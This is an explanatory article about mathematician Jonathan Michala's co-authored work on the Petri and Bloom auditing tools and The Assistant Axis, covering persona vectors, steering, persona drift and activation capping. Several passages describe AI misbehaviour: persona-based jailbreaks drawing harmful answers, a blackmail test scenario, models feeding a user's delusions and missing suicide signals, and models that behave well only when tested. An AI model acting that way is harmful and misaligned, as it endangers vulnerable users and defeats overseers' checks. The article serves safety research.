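# Jonathan Michala's research on assistant personas and behavioral auditing

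## Jonathan Michala's role and the purpose of the three projects

Jonathan Michala is a mathematician who works in AI safety, which aims to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. He co-authored three projects on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In October 2025, Fronsdal, Gupta and colleagues released Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model tests another in invented situations. That December, *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) introduced a companion tool that measures how often a model shows one chosen behavior. A month later, *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal numerical activity of three models for traces of the helpful character that a chatbot plays by default.

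Michala earned his PhD in mathematics at the University of Southern California (USC) and then became a research manager at MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers. His MATS staff biography, *Jonathan Michala*, listed him as Senior Research Manager in July 2026. MATS's team page from November 2026 has no biography of him, so he may no longer have held that title by then.

MATS traces Michala's interest in AI safety to the Effective Altruism Club at Duke University. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money, and many people in it regard advanced AI as a serious danger. More recently, he took the AISF alignment course, an introduction to the field, and joined USC's AI Safety Club. He also took part in SPAR, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for part-time projects. MATS gives no dates for these activities.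 Michala does not appear to have published a separate statement of his views on AI risk.

MATS pairs newer researchers, called scholars or fellows, with established mentors to work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), governance and security. MATS says its main goal is to grow these fields. Its autumn 2026 program ran for ten weeks, from September 28 to December 4, with an extension for some fellows.

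Mentors provide the research direction, and research managers do much of the other work. In a MATS hiring post, senior research manager Daniel Filan says the job consists mostly of conversations that keep scholars productive, help them and their mentors understand each other, and work out what scholars will do next. His colleague Jeffrey Heninger places the role between researcher and teacher. Some scholars want a manager who will discuss technical details with them in depth, others need help with scheduling, and some mainly need someone to talk to when the work goes badly. Senior managers also lead teams of three or four other managers.

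Filan roughly estimates how much research management helps. Scholars say on average that it lets them get 18% more done, so a manager with six scholars would add 6 × 0.18 = 1.08, or about one extra scholar's output. These figures are the scholars' own guesses, and Filan calls it "plausible but not obvious" that they should be taken at face value. His experience with authorship is more relevant to Michala. Filan became a co-author on one of his scholars' papers and considers himself lucky. Heninger says that managers work on many projects without being the main person driving them. A research manager's name on a paper can therefore reflect anything from steady advice to a large part of the work.

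### Two papers from June 2025

Michala was an author on two machine learning papers before any of the three projects came out, and both list USC as his affiliation. He is seventh of nine authors on one of them, *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025). The paper addresses a problem with language models sold through an API, a connection over which a customer's program sends text and receives text back. The customer can't see which model is answering, so a provider could save money by serving a quantized copy without saying so. A quantized copy is one whose internal numbers have been rounded to make it cheaper to run. The provider could also serve a version with altered behavior.

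The test applies to open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, because the customer can then run a genuine copy for comparison. For each prompt, the tester collects one answer from the API and many from the genuine copy. Each answer then gets a score. The genuine model ranks all possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) by likelihood at every step, so the tester looks up the rank of each token in the answer and averages the logarithms of those ranks. What matters is where the API's answer falls among the others. If it scores above 70 of 100 reference answers, its percentile is 0.70. In general, with $m$ reference answers to a prompt, the percentile is

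$$r = \frac{b + u\,t}{m}$$

Here $b$ is the number of reference answers that score below the API's answer, $t$ is the number that tie with it, and $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks the ties. If the API serves the genuine model, its answer comes from the same distribution as the reference answers and is equally likely to have any rank among them. Over many prompts, the percentiles should therefore spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises test, a standard statistical test, measures how far they depart from an even spread. The tester concludes that the models differ when a departure that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

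The test is also designed to work against a dishonest provider, which might watch for audits and send suspicious-looking questions to the genuine model, or use the cheap substitute only some of the time. It needs only one API call per prompt and works with ordinary user questions, so the provider has little to spot. Zhu and colleagues found that it detected substitutions more reliably than two competing tests given the same number of API calls. This held for quantized models, models with extra training, models with a hidden prompt that unlocks harmful answers, and entirely different models.

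The mathematical guarantee requires a score that gives every possible answer a different number, and they acknowledge that the average log-rank doesn't do that. They chose it because, of five candidate scores, it separated models best in simulated trials. The test also can't be used on closed models, since outsiders have no genuine copy to compare against.

*Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues, 2025) examines the inside of models instead. Michala is the third of five authors. The paper studies sentence embeddings, which are vectors (ordered lists of numbers) that represent sentences. A search engine, for example, can use them to find sentences with similar meanings. A common way to make a sentence embedding is to compute a vector for each token and average them. Averaging mixes the token vectors together, which makes it hard to tell what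 any part of the result represents.

Their remedy is to write each token's vector as a weighted sum of a few entries from a learned dictionary of vectors, which they call atoms. They train the dictionary to rebuild the token vectors and, at the same time, to predict grammatical labels, so that the atoms line up with things a person can name. Averaging then does no damage to the bookkeeping. The sentence vector $\mathbf{s}$ is a sum over the same atoms with averaged weights, $\mathbf{s} = \sum_k \bar z_k \mathbf{d}_k$, where $\mathbf{d}_k$ is atom $k$ and $\bar z_k$ its average weight in the sentence. The contribution of atom $k$ is

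$$a_k = \bar z_k \,\langle \mathbf{d}_k, \mathbf{s}\rangle,$$

the amount the sentence uses that atom times how strongly the atom points in the direction of the whole. Summed over all atoms, the contributions equal the squared length of $\mathbf{s}$, so dividing by that total turns them into shares.

Tehenan and colleagues drew 20,000 sentences from the Brown corpus, a standard collection of American English, and ran them through three embedding models. A linear classifier predicted a word's part of speech from its vector with an accuracy of up to 0.89, and a nonlinear one reached 0.94, so most of this grammatical information lies along straight directions in the vector space. They studied the averaging step on one small model with 64 atoms, where nouns, verbs and proper nouns contributed most to the sentence vector and punctuation contributed very little. They call the work a proof of concept,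 which seems right. For instance, they describe the same atom as a detector of adjectives in one place and of adverbs in another, so the labels deserve some caution.

Neither paper is about assistant personas, but together they use the same two kinds of evidence as the later projects. The API test evaluates a model only by its answers, as Petri and Bloom do. The embedding study decomposes the vectors inside a model, and *The Assistant Axis* also studies a model's internals.

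### Place in the author lists

Michala is fourth of eight authors on both Petri and Bloom. Seven people worked on both tools, while Stephen McAleer worked only on Petri and Jacqueline Tay only on Bloom. Michala is third of five authors on *The Assistant Axis*. In machine learning, the first authors listed usually did most of the hands-on work and the last ones supervised it, so a middle position is weak evidence of what someone contributed. None of the three projects has a published breakdown of who did what, so Michala's individual share can't be determined.

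*The Assistant Axis* lists Michala as an author, whereas Avery Griffin, who has also worked as a research manager at MATS, is thanked in the acknowledgments for "supporting the programs". This is a small clue that Michala contributed something beyond program support, but it doesn't show what he did.

His affiliation is easy to get wrong because two training programs are connected to this work. The other is the Anthropic Fellows Program, run by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Anthropic says fellows spend four months on a safety research question, with its researchers as mentors and about $15,000 a month for computing. The mentors pitch project ideas, and the fellows choose among them and aim for a public result such as a paper. More than 200 people have gone through the program since early 2025.

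Lu and colleagues did their research under both MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program. The paper lists Christina Lu under both programs and the University of Oxford, three authors under Anthropic, and Michala under MATS alone. In *Petri 2.0* (2026), an update on the tool, Anthropic also credits both programs for Petri, but in a later announcement it credits only its Fellows program. Neither Anthropic nor MATS calls Michala an Anthropic Fellow, though a reader could easily conclude that everyone on these teams was one.

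MATS doesn't present him as one of its fellows on these projects either. It names Isha Gupta as the fellow on its page for Petri by Fronsdal and colleagues, and Lu on its page for the paper by Lu and colleagues. Given the job he held in July 2026, he may well have joined the projects as a staff member, but MATS has not published his start date.

### What the projects were for

All three projects start from how developers build a chat model. The model first learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. At that stage it has no settled character, and will continue a pirate's letter as a pirate or a physics lecture as a lecturer. Developers then turn this text predictor into an assistant through post-training. They may have the model imitate carefully chosen conversations, reward it for the kinds of answers that people have rated highly, and train it against a written set of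 principles. The assistant persona is the helpful character that the model plays by default after post-training. Lu and colleagues think the model is still predicting what a character would say, and that post-training has made it very good at one character in particular.

It is hard to know how well that character holds up in an unusual or risky situation without putting the model into one, and doing this by hand is slow. In an example from Anthropic, a researcher wants to know whether a model would resort to blackmail to protect its goals, so they cast it as an email overseer at a fictional company. Someone then has to write the emails, build the software tools, run the model and read everything it did.

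Petri uses other language models to do most of this. The researcher describes the scenario in a few plain sentences, called the seed instruction. A model called the auditor acts out the scenario, playing the user and inventing the surroundings, including the results that the fake tools return. The model under test, called the target, responds as it would to a real user. The judge, also a language model, then reads the transcript and scores it for behaviors such as deception or flattery. Bloom divides the work in much the same way but generates its scenarios from the description of a single behavior.

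Petri's purpose was to widen the search for bad behavior. Anthropic argued in its introduction to the tool that models can go wrong in far more ways than researchers could test by hand, and that a team able to check only a handful of behaviors will miss much of what matters. It also hoped that more people would audit models. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation nonprofit, so that the industry will see Petri's results as neutral.

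Gupta and colleagues built Bloom for researchers who have already identified a worrying behavior and want to measure how often it occurs and how severe it gets. Bloom can write new tests for that behavior, which is useful because good tests take researchers a lot of time to develop and can lose their value once they appear in the training data of newer models.

Both tools study the target model only through its inputs and outputs, while *The Assistant Axis* examines models' internal activations. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Each list is a vector, which marks a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers can test whether a direction in that space corresponds to a trait such as flattery. If one does, they can track the trait while the model is writing, or shift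 the activations along that direction and see whether the behavior changes.

Lu and colleagues wanted to know whether the assistant persona has a direction of this kind, and how reliably a model stays in character. In a lay summary of *The Assistant Axis* for ICML, a machine learning conference, they describe the practical problem of normally professional models that take on evil alter egos or feed a user's delusions, and ask whether another character has replaced the assistant in such cases. Their alignment goal was to help developers notice when a model slips out of its intended character and prevent it from doing so. They tried to keep models in character with a technique called activation capping.

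## Finding the assistant persona in a model's activations

To find the assistant persona inside a model, Lu and colleagues first needed other characters to compare it with. They worked with three open-weight chat models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The number before each "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts.

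Lu and colleagues' method builds on persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to one trait, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or making things up. Researchers find it by prompting the model to show the trait, prompting it again to avoid the trait, and subtracting the average activations in the second case from those in the first. Chen and colleagues used these vectors to detect changes in a model's character after further training, and proposed steering the model during training to prevent such changes. Their method requires choosing each trait in advance, whereas Lu and colleagues wanted to map many characters and find the assistant's position among them.

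### Mapping 275 characters

The team listed 275 roles with help from Claude Sonnet 4, including editor, gamer, oracle and ghost. They gave each role five system prompts, which are instructions a model reads before a conversation starts. They prepared 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how one views people who take credit for others' work. Each model answered every question under each of the role's five prompts, giving 1,200 responses per role. For the default assistant, the team asked the same questions under four neutral system prompts and once with no system prompt, for another 1,200 responses.

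Models don't always adopt the role they are given, so the team had another model, GPT-4.1 mini, judge whether each response was fully in character, partly in character (the model still called itself an AI but showed some of the role) or not in character. They discarded the responses that were not in character and grouped the full and partial ones separately. Each group needed at least ten responses to produce a vector, so one role could yield both a "fully robot" and a "somewhat robot" vector.

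A role vector is the model's average middle-layer activation over all the tokens in one such set of responses. Since every character answers the same questions, the averages differ mainly because of the character. The team ended up with 448 role vectors for Gemma, 463 for Qwen and 377 for Llama.

Hundreds of points in thousands of dimensions are hard to picture, so the team used principal component analysis to find the main directions in which they vary. The method centers the points at zero, then finds the line along which they spread out most, which is the first principal component. Each later component is the line of greatest remaining spread at right angles to all the earlier ones.

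It took only 4 components in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama to explain 70% of the variance (a measure of spread) among the role vectors. It would have taken hundreds if the characters differed in hundreds of unrelated ways. Lu and colleagues call the space these components define "persona space". On 18,777 ordinary chat responses, its components explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations. The rest probably reflects what the responses were about and how the model worded them.

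The first component means much the same thing in all three models. Roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant lie toward one end, and ghosts, bards and leviathans toward the other. The models' activation spaces can't be compared directly, so the team correlated the roles' scores on each model's first component. The correlation was above 0.92 for every pair of models (1 would be perfect agreement). Later components match less well, and Gemma's third is almost unrelated to the other two models' third components.

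The team calculated the components from the role vectors alone, then placed the default assistant on the map. On the first component, the assistant was close to one end, 3% of the way in from the most extreme role. On each of the next nine, it was at least 27% of the way in from either end. Nothing in the calculation forced this result, so it is good evidence that similarity to the assistant is a major way characters differ inside these models. The result could still depend on the choice of roles, since a list with fewer roles like ghost and leviathan might produce a different first component. The team's second map, made from 240 character traits instead of roles, eases that worry a little. Its main component runs from traits like calm and conscientious to traits like flippant and bitter.

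### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues then defined a direction that uses the default assistant explicitly. The Assistant Axis is the default assistant's mean activation minus the mean of the fully role-played vectors:

$$\mathbf{a} = \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{r}_i$$

Here $\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{default}}$ is the mean activation over the default assistant's responses, and $\mathbf{r}_1, \dots, \mathbf{r}_n$ are the role vectors from responses that were fully in character. Each layer has its own axis.

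A made-up two-dimensional example shows how the axis differs from the first component. Suppose a model has only four roles, with the activations in the table. The average role is at (5, 2) and the default assistant is at (9, 5), so the axis is (9, 5) − (5, 2) = (4, 3). Dividing by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.8, 0.6). The default assistant's projection onto the axis is 0.8 × 9 + 0.6 × 5 = 10.2. The four roles spread out mostly from left to right, so the first component is the horizontal direction, (1, 0).

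| Character | Activation | Projection on first component | Projection on Assistant Axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default assistant | (9, 5) | 9 | 10.2 |
| Consultant | (9, 3) | 9 | 9.0 |
| Teacher | (7, 0) | 7 | 5.6 |
| Poet | (3, 4) | 3 | 4.8 |
| Ghost | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.4 |

The consultant and the assistant have the same score on the first component. The axis separates them because it also includes the second component, on which the assistant scores higher than any role.

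The cosine similarity of the two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, is 0.8 in this example. In the real models it was above 0.71 at the middle layer and above 0.60 at every layer. The two directions also had similar effects in most of the experiments. The team still recommends the axis, because the first component may not correspond to the assistant in every model. For example, they found that the default assistant did not sit at an end of the first component in Llama 3.1 70B, which is closely related to one of their three models.

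The axis is built by subtracting the average role from the default assistant, so the assistant will always score higher on it than the average role does, and the axis's existence proves little. Its closeness to the first principal component is better evidence that it captures something important, and the steering experiments are better still.

A single direction also leaves out part of the assistant persona. Lu and colleagues think the persona probably isn't purely linear and that some of it is probably in the model's weights without showing up in the activations. Subtraction is a problem too, because it removes whatever the assistant and the role-played characters have in common. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Are My Names* that these share quite a lot. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many narrower features, to compare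 the default assistant, four role-played personas and characters in stories that the model wrote. At the middle of the three layers they studied in Gemma 3 4B, the assistant shared 44 features with the role-played personas but only 7 with the story characters. This suggests that a model told to play a character, such as a dog named Poppy, is still partly the assistant.

### Steering toward and away from the assistant

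So far the evidence only shows a correlation between assistant-like characters and assistant-like activations. To test whether the axis affects behavior, Lu and colleagues added a multiple of it to the model's activations at every token in a middle layer. In the two-dimensional example, moving the default assistant 5 units backward along the axis would take it from (9, 5) to (5, 2), the position of the average role.

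Their first test used 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer and debugger. A model given one of these roles will often still say that it is an AI. The team asked each model five questions about its identity under four system prompts per role, and DeepSeek-V3 judged who seemed to be answering. Steering away from the assistant made all three models more likely to take on another identity. Qwen tended to invent a human life and once claimed to be an economist born in São Paulo. Gemma tended to take on nonhuman characters, and Llama took on human and nonhuman identities about equally often.

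With stronger steering, Gemma and Llama shifted to a theatrical style of mystical, poetic prose, and Qwen sometimes did too. Anthropic suggests that this may be what average role-playing looks like at its extreme. That would fit how the team built the axis, since its far end represents no particular character.

The second test measured safety using persona-based jailbreaks, which are prompts that assign a model a character who would answer questions the model would normally refuse. The team drew 1,100 pairs of jailbreak and question, covering 44 categories of harm, from a 2023 dataset by Shah and colleagues. DeepSeek-V3 again judged the responses, and its ratings matched a human evaluator's on 91.6% of a sample of 200. Without steering, the jailbreaks produced harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when the same questions were asked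 without a jailbreak.

Steering toward the assistant significantly reduced harmful answers. Refusals rose slightly in some models, but the models usually engaged with the question and gave a harmless answer. Steering away from the assistant made harmful answers slightly more common.

Lu and colleagues graph the drop but don't state the rates. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, give figures for a similar test on Qwen 3 32B, with one persona-based jailbreak and 315 harmful requests in each of nine languages. Without steering, the model gave clear, useful help with 51.1% of the requests. Steering it toward the assistant cut this by more than half, to 22.9%, while steering it away raised it to 57.7%.

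These experiments show that changing activations along the axis changes behavior. Random interference would be unlikely to make a model safer when steered one way and less safe when steered the other, although the original paper would be stronger if it had also tested random directions. It is less clear whether the model relies on this direction without steering, because steering could work by disturbing other processes that happen to overlap with the axis.

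*ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark for long coding sessions, tested steering on Qwen 3 32B in sessions where the model had moved away from the assistant persona. Steering brought the projection on the axis back toward its usual value, but the judge's score for the model's behavior did not recover. A normal projection therefore doesn't guarantee normal behavior, at least in that setting.

### Where the axis comes from

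Post-training might create the axis, or the model might already have something like it from pre-training. Lu and colleagues investigated this using base models, which have only been pre-trained.

They first fed the base version of Gemma the responses that the chat version had written, and repeated the analysis. For every role, the two versions' vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.99. The first components were also similar, at 0.93, and the default assistant was again at one end. Since the chat model had written all the text, this shows that the base model already distinguishes the characters when it reads them, but not which characters it would play if it wrote the text itself.

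A second experiment addresses that question more directly. The team took the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base versions. Base models aren't trained to answer questions, so the team had them complete sentences in which a speaker describes their job or personality, 400 times per sentence at each steering strength. Steering toward the assistant produced more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. The speakers also described themselves as friendlier and kinder. Gemma's speakers became less outgoing and less anxious, while Llama's became less creative and curious.

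The most natural reading is that the assistant persona borrows from helpful human characters in the pre-training text, and that post-training adds further associations, such as being an AI. Anthropic makes a stronger claim in its summary of the research, saying that the axes of the base models and their chat versions looked very similar. The paper directly compares the two only for Gemma, and it compares role vectors and components rather than the axes themselves. Lu and colleagues left the base-model result out of their later ICML abstract, perhaps only to save space.

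In February 2026, the result became part of a broader theory, presented in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026). According to the theory, a language model learns to simulate a huge range of characters during pre-training, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. This explains some odd results, such as why models trained to write insecure code have gone on to express a desire to harm people. If the training makes the assistant more like someone who would sabotage code, malice in other situations is less surprising.

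Marks and colleagues call the Assistant Axis "direct evidence" that post-training selects a region of an existing persona space. That seems too strong for experiments on two base models, only one of which the team mapped. Their theory also isn't an independent check on the earlier findings, since Jack Lindsey co-authored their paper as well as the persona vectors and Assistant Axis papers. Marks and colleagues do raise the important caveat that representations that survive from pre-training may be easier for researchers to interpret than new ones, which would make the evidence look more favorable to their theory than it should.

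They are also unsure how much of a model's behavior the assistant persona explains. The model might be a neutral simulator, with any goals belonging to the character, or it might have goals of its own and merely play the assistant. The axis can't settle this, because a model that was only playing the assistant would also need to represent that role.

### Other models and other languages

All three models in the original study are dense, so they use all their parameters for every token. Many other models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Only Qwen had been trained in step-by-step reasoning, and the team turned its reasoning mode off. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that none of the three was a frontier model, and say that repeating the work on frontier, mixture-of-experts and reasoning models would help show how the assistant is represented in widely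 used products.

The 2026 follow-up studies leave much of that gap open. Danilov and colleagues used smaller models, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. Yoo and colleagues used the original three models again and did most of their analysis on Qwen. They did reproduce the English axis from just 30 roles and 50 questions, with a cosine similarity of 0.964 to the published one, so the result doesn't depend on the full set of prompts.

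The axis depends on the language of the prompts. Yoo and colleagues translated the prompts into 30 other languages and extracted a new axis from Qwen in each. Cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili and averaged 0.743. Noise can't easily explain the Swahili result, since two separate Swahili runs agreed at 0.886. Languages with more text on the web generally matched English better, but Chinese was an exception, at only 0.62. An AI model did the translations and no native speakers checked them, so some of the differences may come from the wording.

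The English axis still worked as a steering direction in other languages. Steering away from the assistant with a language's own axis raised the rate of harmful help by only 2.1 percentage points more than steering with the English axis.

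## Persona drift in conversations and activation capping

In the steering experiments, Lu and colleagues artificially pushed models along the Assistant Axis. They also wanted to know whether an ordinary conversation can move a model away from the assistant persona when nobody is trying to jailbreak it. They call this persona drift.

To get enough conversations, the team had another model play the user, much as Petri does. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each served as the auditor, to limit the effect of any one model's quirks. The conversations covered coding, writing, therapy-like support and the philosophy of AI. For each domain, the team wrote five users with short backstories, such as a graduate student struggling with perfectionism who turns to a chatbot late at night. Kimi K2 generated 20 topics per user, which made 100 conversations per domain, each up to 15 turns long. With three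 auditors and three models under test, the total was 3,600 conversations.

All three models stayed near the assistant persona in coding conversations, and mostly did in writing conversations too. Their projections on the axis fell much lower in therapy-like and philosophical conversations, whichever auditor played the user. Gemma also drifted in some writing tasks, probably because users asked for particular creative voices, and Llama drifted more in philosophical conversations than in therapy-like ones.

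The simulated users were told that the purpose was to evoke "interesting persona behavior" in the other model. These instructions were the same in every domain, so they can't explain why therapy differed from coding, but they may have made the drift larger than it would be with real users. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes evidence that models playing an assigned character gradually lose it and return to their default way of responding, so an auditor playing a distressed student may be less convincing at turn 15 than at turn 2. Someone read all the transcripts to check that they sounded natural, but Lu and colleagues still think the conversations probably aren't fully realistic and suggest repeating the experiment with people.

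Fifteen turns is also short for coding work. *ContextEcho* used 57 real sessions, mostly coding, donated by users of two coding agents. The researchers copied a session's history up to some point, then asked the model an unrelated question about itself, such as its favorite programming language. A judge scored from 0 to 3 how assistant-like the answer was. On one very long session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower than they did after meaningless filler text of the same length. The change often appeared by the earliest point measured and didn't build up steadily.

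This doesn't contradict the original result, because the benchmark measures the style of an answer, not the model's activations. A model's activations could stay near the assistant persona while it writes code, and it could still answer a personal question more freely afterwards. Naming Python as a favorite language is also far from harmful behavior.

### What moves a model along the axis

To look for the causes of drift, the team converted 15,000 user messages per model into embeddings. They then used ridge regression, a form of linear regression suited to inputs with many variables, to predict where the model's next reply would fall on the axis. The embeddings explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the replies' positions, but only 10% of the variance in how far each reply had moved from the previous one.

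A made-up example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a request for a checklist usually brings a model to a projection of 6. The model moves up by 4 if its last reply was at 2 and down by 1 if its last reply was at 7. The message predicts the new position well, but predicting the change also requires the starting point.

Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message rather than on its previous position. That seems broadly right, although they didn't include the previous position in their regression. Earlier turns can also matter indirectly, because users respond to what the model has just said.

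The team then grouped similar messages and checked which groups came before the highest and lowest projections. Well-defined tasks, technical questions, editing requests and practical how-to questions kept models near the assistant persona. Models moved away from it when users disclosed emotional vulnerability, pressed them to reflect on their own workings, demanded that they describe what their experience feels like, or asked for writing in a specific voice.

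In one conversation, a jailbreak cast Qwen as a broker of inside information, and its projection dropped as it played along. The projection fell when the user asked about the character's background and rose when the user asked for explanations, such as how a hobby trader might do research. After enough of these ordinary questions, the projection returned to the assistant's usual range. Qwen had consistently gone along with the earlier unethical requests, but it then refused a request about a fake passport in half of the reruns.

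### Why distance from the assistant matters

Drift matters more if models behave worse in other characters, so the team tested this separately. They combined their 275 roles with 10 harmless questions to produce 2,750 opening exchanges at different positions on the axis. They followed each opening with 440 harmful questions, one at a time, and recorded how often the model gave a harmful answer.

Harmful answers were more common when the opening reply was farther from the assistant end, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation in harm. Models near that end very rarely gave harmful answers, while models far from it gave them only some of the time.

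The angel and demon roles illustrate why, since they are about equally far from the assistant but the demon gave harmful answers more often. The axis measures how much a character differs from the assistant, and two characters can differ from it equally in different ways. Anthropic suggests that a model that leaves the assistant persona also leaves behind the safeguards it acquired in post-training. Its behavior then depends on the new character, and an angel still has reasons to refuse harmful requests.

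This test used characters that researchers assigned with a prompt. A model that drifts equally far from the assistant persona during a long conversation about its feelings may behave differently from one told to play a demon.

### How activation capping works

Steering changes a model's activations even in answers that were already fine. Activation capping changes them only when the projection on the Assistant Axis falls too low. At each chosen layer, it applies this rule:

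$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} - \mathbf{v}\,\min(\langle \mathbf{h}, \mathbf{v}\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the activation vector for a token, $\mathbf{v}$ is that layer's Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, $\langle \mathbf{h}, \mathbf{v}\rangle$ is the projection of $\mathbf{h}$ on the axis, and $\tau$ is the lowest projection allowed. The arrow means the result replaces the old activation.

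With $\tau = 5$, a projection of 2 gives $\min(2 - 5, 0) = -3$, so the rule adds $3\mathbf{v}$ and raises the projection to 5. A projection of 7 gives $\min(7 - 5, 0) = 0$, so nothing changes. The rule therefore sets a minimum on the projection, even though it is called a cap. It doesn't change the activation's components in directions orthogonal to $\mathbf{v}$.

The team tried setting $\tau$ to the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the projections of 912,000 responses per model, most of them from characters other than the default assistant. The 25th percentile gave the best balance between reducing harm and preserving capabilities, and it was close to the default assistant's average projection.

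That is puzzling, because the assistant should score higher than most other characters, well above the 25th percentile. Counting percentiles down from the assistant's end would resolve this, but Lu and colleagues don't say they did. Anthropic describes capping as a light touch that leaves most behavior alone, but a floor near the assistant's own average would still raise many of its ordinary activations, if only slightly.

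Capping a single layer had little effect, so the team tried capping blocks of neighboring layers at different depths. The best results came from capping 8 of Qwen's 64 layers (46 to 53) and 16 of Llama's 80 (56 to 71), in the middle to late part of each model.

### What capping achieved

Lu and colleagues report that capping cut harmful answers to 1,100 persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without reducing capabilities, while Anthropic's summary gives roughly 50%. *Assistants That Assist Consistently*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the rates for each model. Harmful answers fell from 83% to 41% in Qwen and from 65% to 33% in Llama, about half in both cases, so half is the safer figure. This is a large improvement, but the capped models still gave harmful answers to about a third or more of the jailbreaks.

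The team measured capabilities with four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Problems used |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 541 |
| MMLU Pro | General knowledge | 1,400 |
| GSM8k | Math | 1,000 |
| EQ-Bench | Emotional intelligence | 171 |

Scores held steady or rose slightly. For example, Qwen went from 81% to 83% on GSM8k, and Llama went from 83.1% to 84.1% on EQ-Bench. These gains are too small to mean much, since the team saw scores differ by 2% to 3% between two software packages for running the models.

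The team chose the floor and the layers using the same jailbreaks and benchmarks they used to measure the benefit. When researchers try many settings and keep the best one, some of its advantage is usually luck. Luck is unlikely to explain a halving of harmful answers across 1,100 prompts, but it could hide a small loss of capability. A new set of jailbreaks would have been a better test.

The benchmarks also don't measure some likely side effects. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, tested a different way of making a model safer while it runs, using small add-ons trained on examples of principled behavior. As with capping, knowledge and math scores barely changed, but the models' refusal rate on harmless requests rose by 10 to 18 percentage points, and they got worse at coding and using software tools. Capping may not have the same side effects, but the four benchmarks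 used to test it wouldn't show them if it did.

### Capping in longer conversations

The team also examined individual conversations to see whether capping helps when a conversation goes wrong gradually, which the jailbreak tests don't show. In one, a user became increasingly convinced that they were uncovering a new theory of AI sentience. Qwen was cautious at first, but its projection fell as the user pushed back, and it eventually endorsed the user's beliefs, even after the user said their family was worried. With capping, Qwen stayed measured about AI consciousness and nudged the user toward healthier behavior.

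Two other conversations involved users in distress. Qwen presented itself as one user's only companion, supported their withdrawal from other people and missed a possible allusion to suicide. Llama claimed a special relationship with the other user and later endorsed a statement that suggested suicidal intent. When capped, both models remained supportive and encouraged the user to connect with other people, and Llama recognized the signs of serious distress. Lu and colleagues don't claim the capped replies were the best possible, and say the right response to a vulnerable user is beyond the scope of their work.

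For the capped versions, the team replayed the original user messages word for word, so differences in what the user said can't explain the differences in the replies. But a real user who received a more careful answer would have written something else next. They might have calmed down, or pushed harder until the capped model gave in. The replays can't show which, and there are too few conversations to show how often capping would help.

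### Later tests and alternatives

The calibration has a clear weakness outside English. Yoo and colleagues compared Qwen's default assistant with a floor set using English text. The assistant was above the floor in English but below it in all 30 other languages, and it tended to be farther below in languages with less text on the web. Capping would therefore intervene even on normal answers in those languages. Yoo and colleagues did not test how this would change the answers, but they suggest that each language may need its own floor.

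In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results for the general idea of intervening only when a projection is low. They tested two such methods on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6-27B, using directions for honesty and compassion instead of the Assistant Axis, and system prompts that told the models to be deceptive or dismissive. One method moves a low projection to a value typical of good behavior. The other reflects it across the threshold. With a threshold of 5, for example, reflection would change a projection of 2 to 8, while capping would change it to 5.

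Both methods preserved capabilities better than steering every token equally, and they produced less repetitive text in conversations of 5 to 10 turns. However, the first method reduced Llama's capabilities when used to steer it toward honesty.

A simpler option, which needs no access to the model's internals, is to remind the model who it is. *ContextEcho* inserted a short scripted exchange with an identity reminder and an example of the expected kind of answer, and this restored the usual style in nearly all the models tested. Control exchanges suggested that part of the effect came from the interruption itself, regardless of its content. Reminders may also become less effective over time. Lowet and Kurzeja found that safety instructions at the start of a conversation became less protective as more text followed them, while interventions applied at every token kept working.

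Lu and colleagues also propose using the projection as a live warning that a model is drifting. One reason for caution is the earlier finding that steering can restore the projection without restoring behavior. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) adds that whether a model seems to have stayed near the assistant can depend on which model's activations researchers read. It is also unclear whether the axis would expose a model that behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere. A proposal on the funding platform Manifund is to build such models and try capping on them.

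### Should a model keep to one persona?

Lu and colleagues distinguish between constructing a persona and stabilizing it, and recommend work on both. They warn that the assistant could have picked up unwanted associations from its training text, or could lack the nuance that difficult situations require. Capping would preserve any such faults because it stabilizes the persona that already exists.

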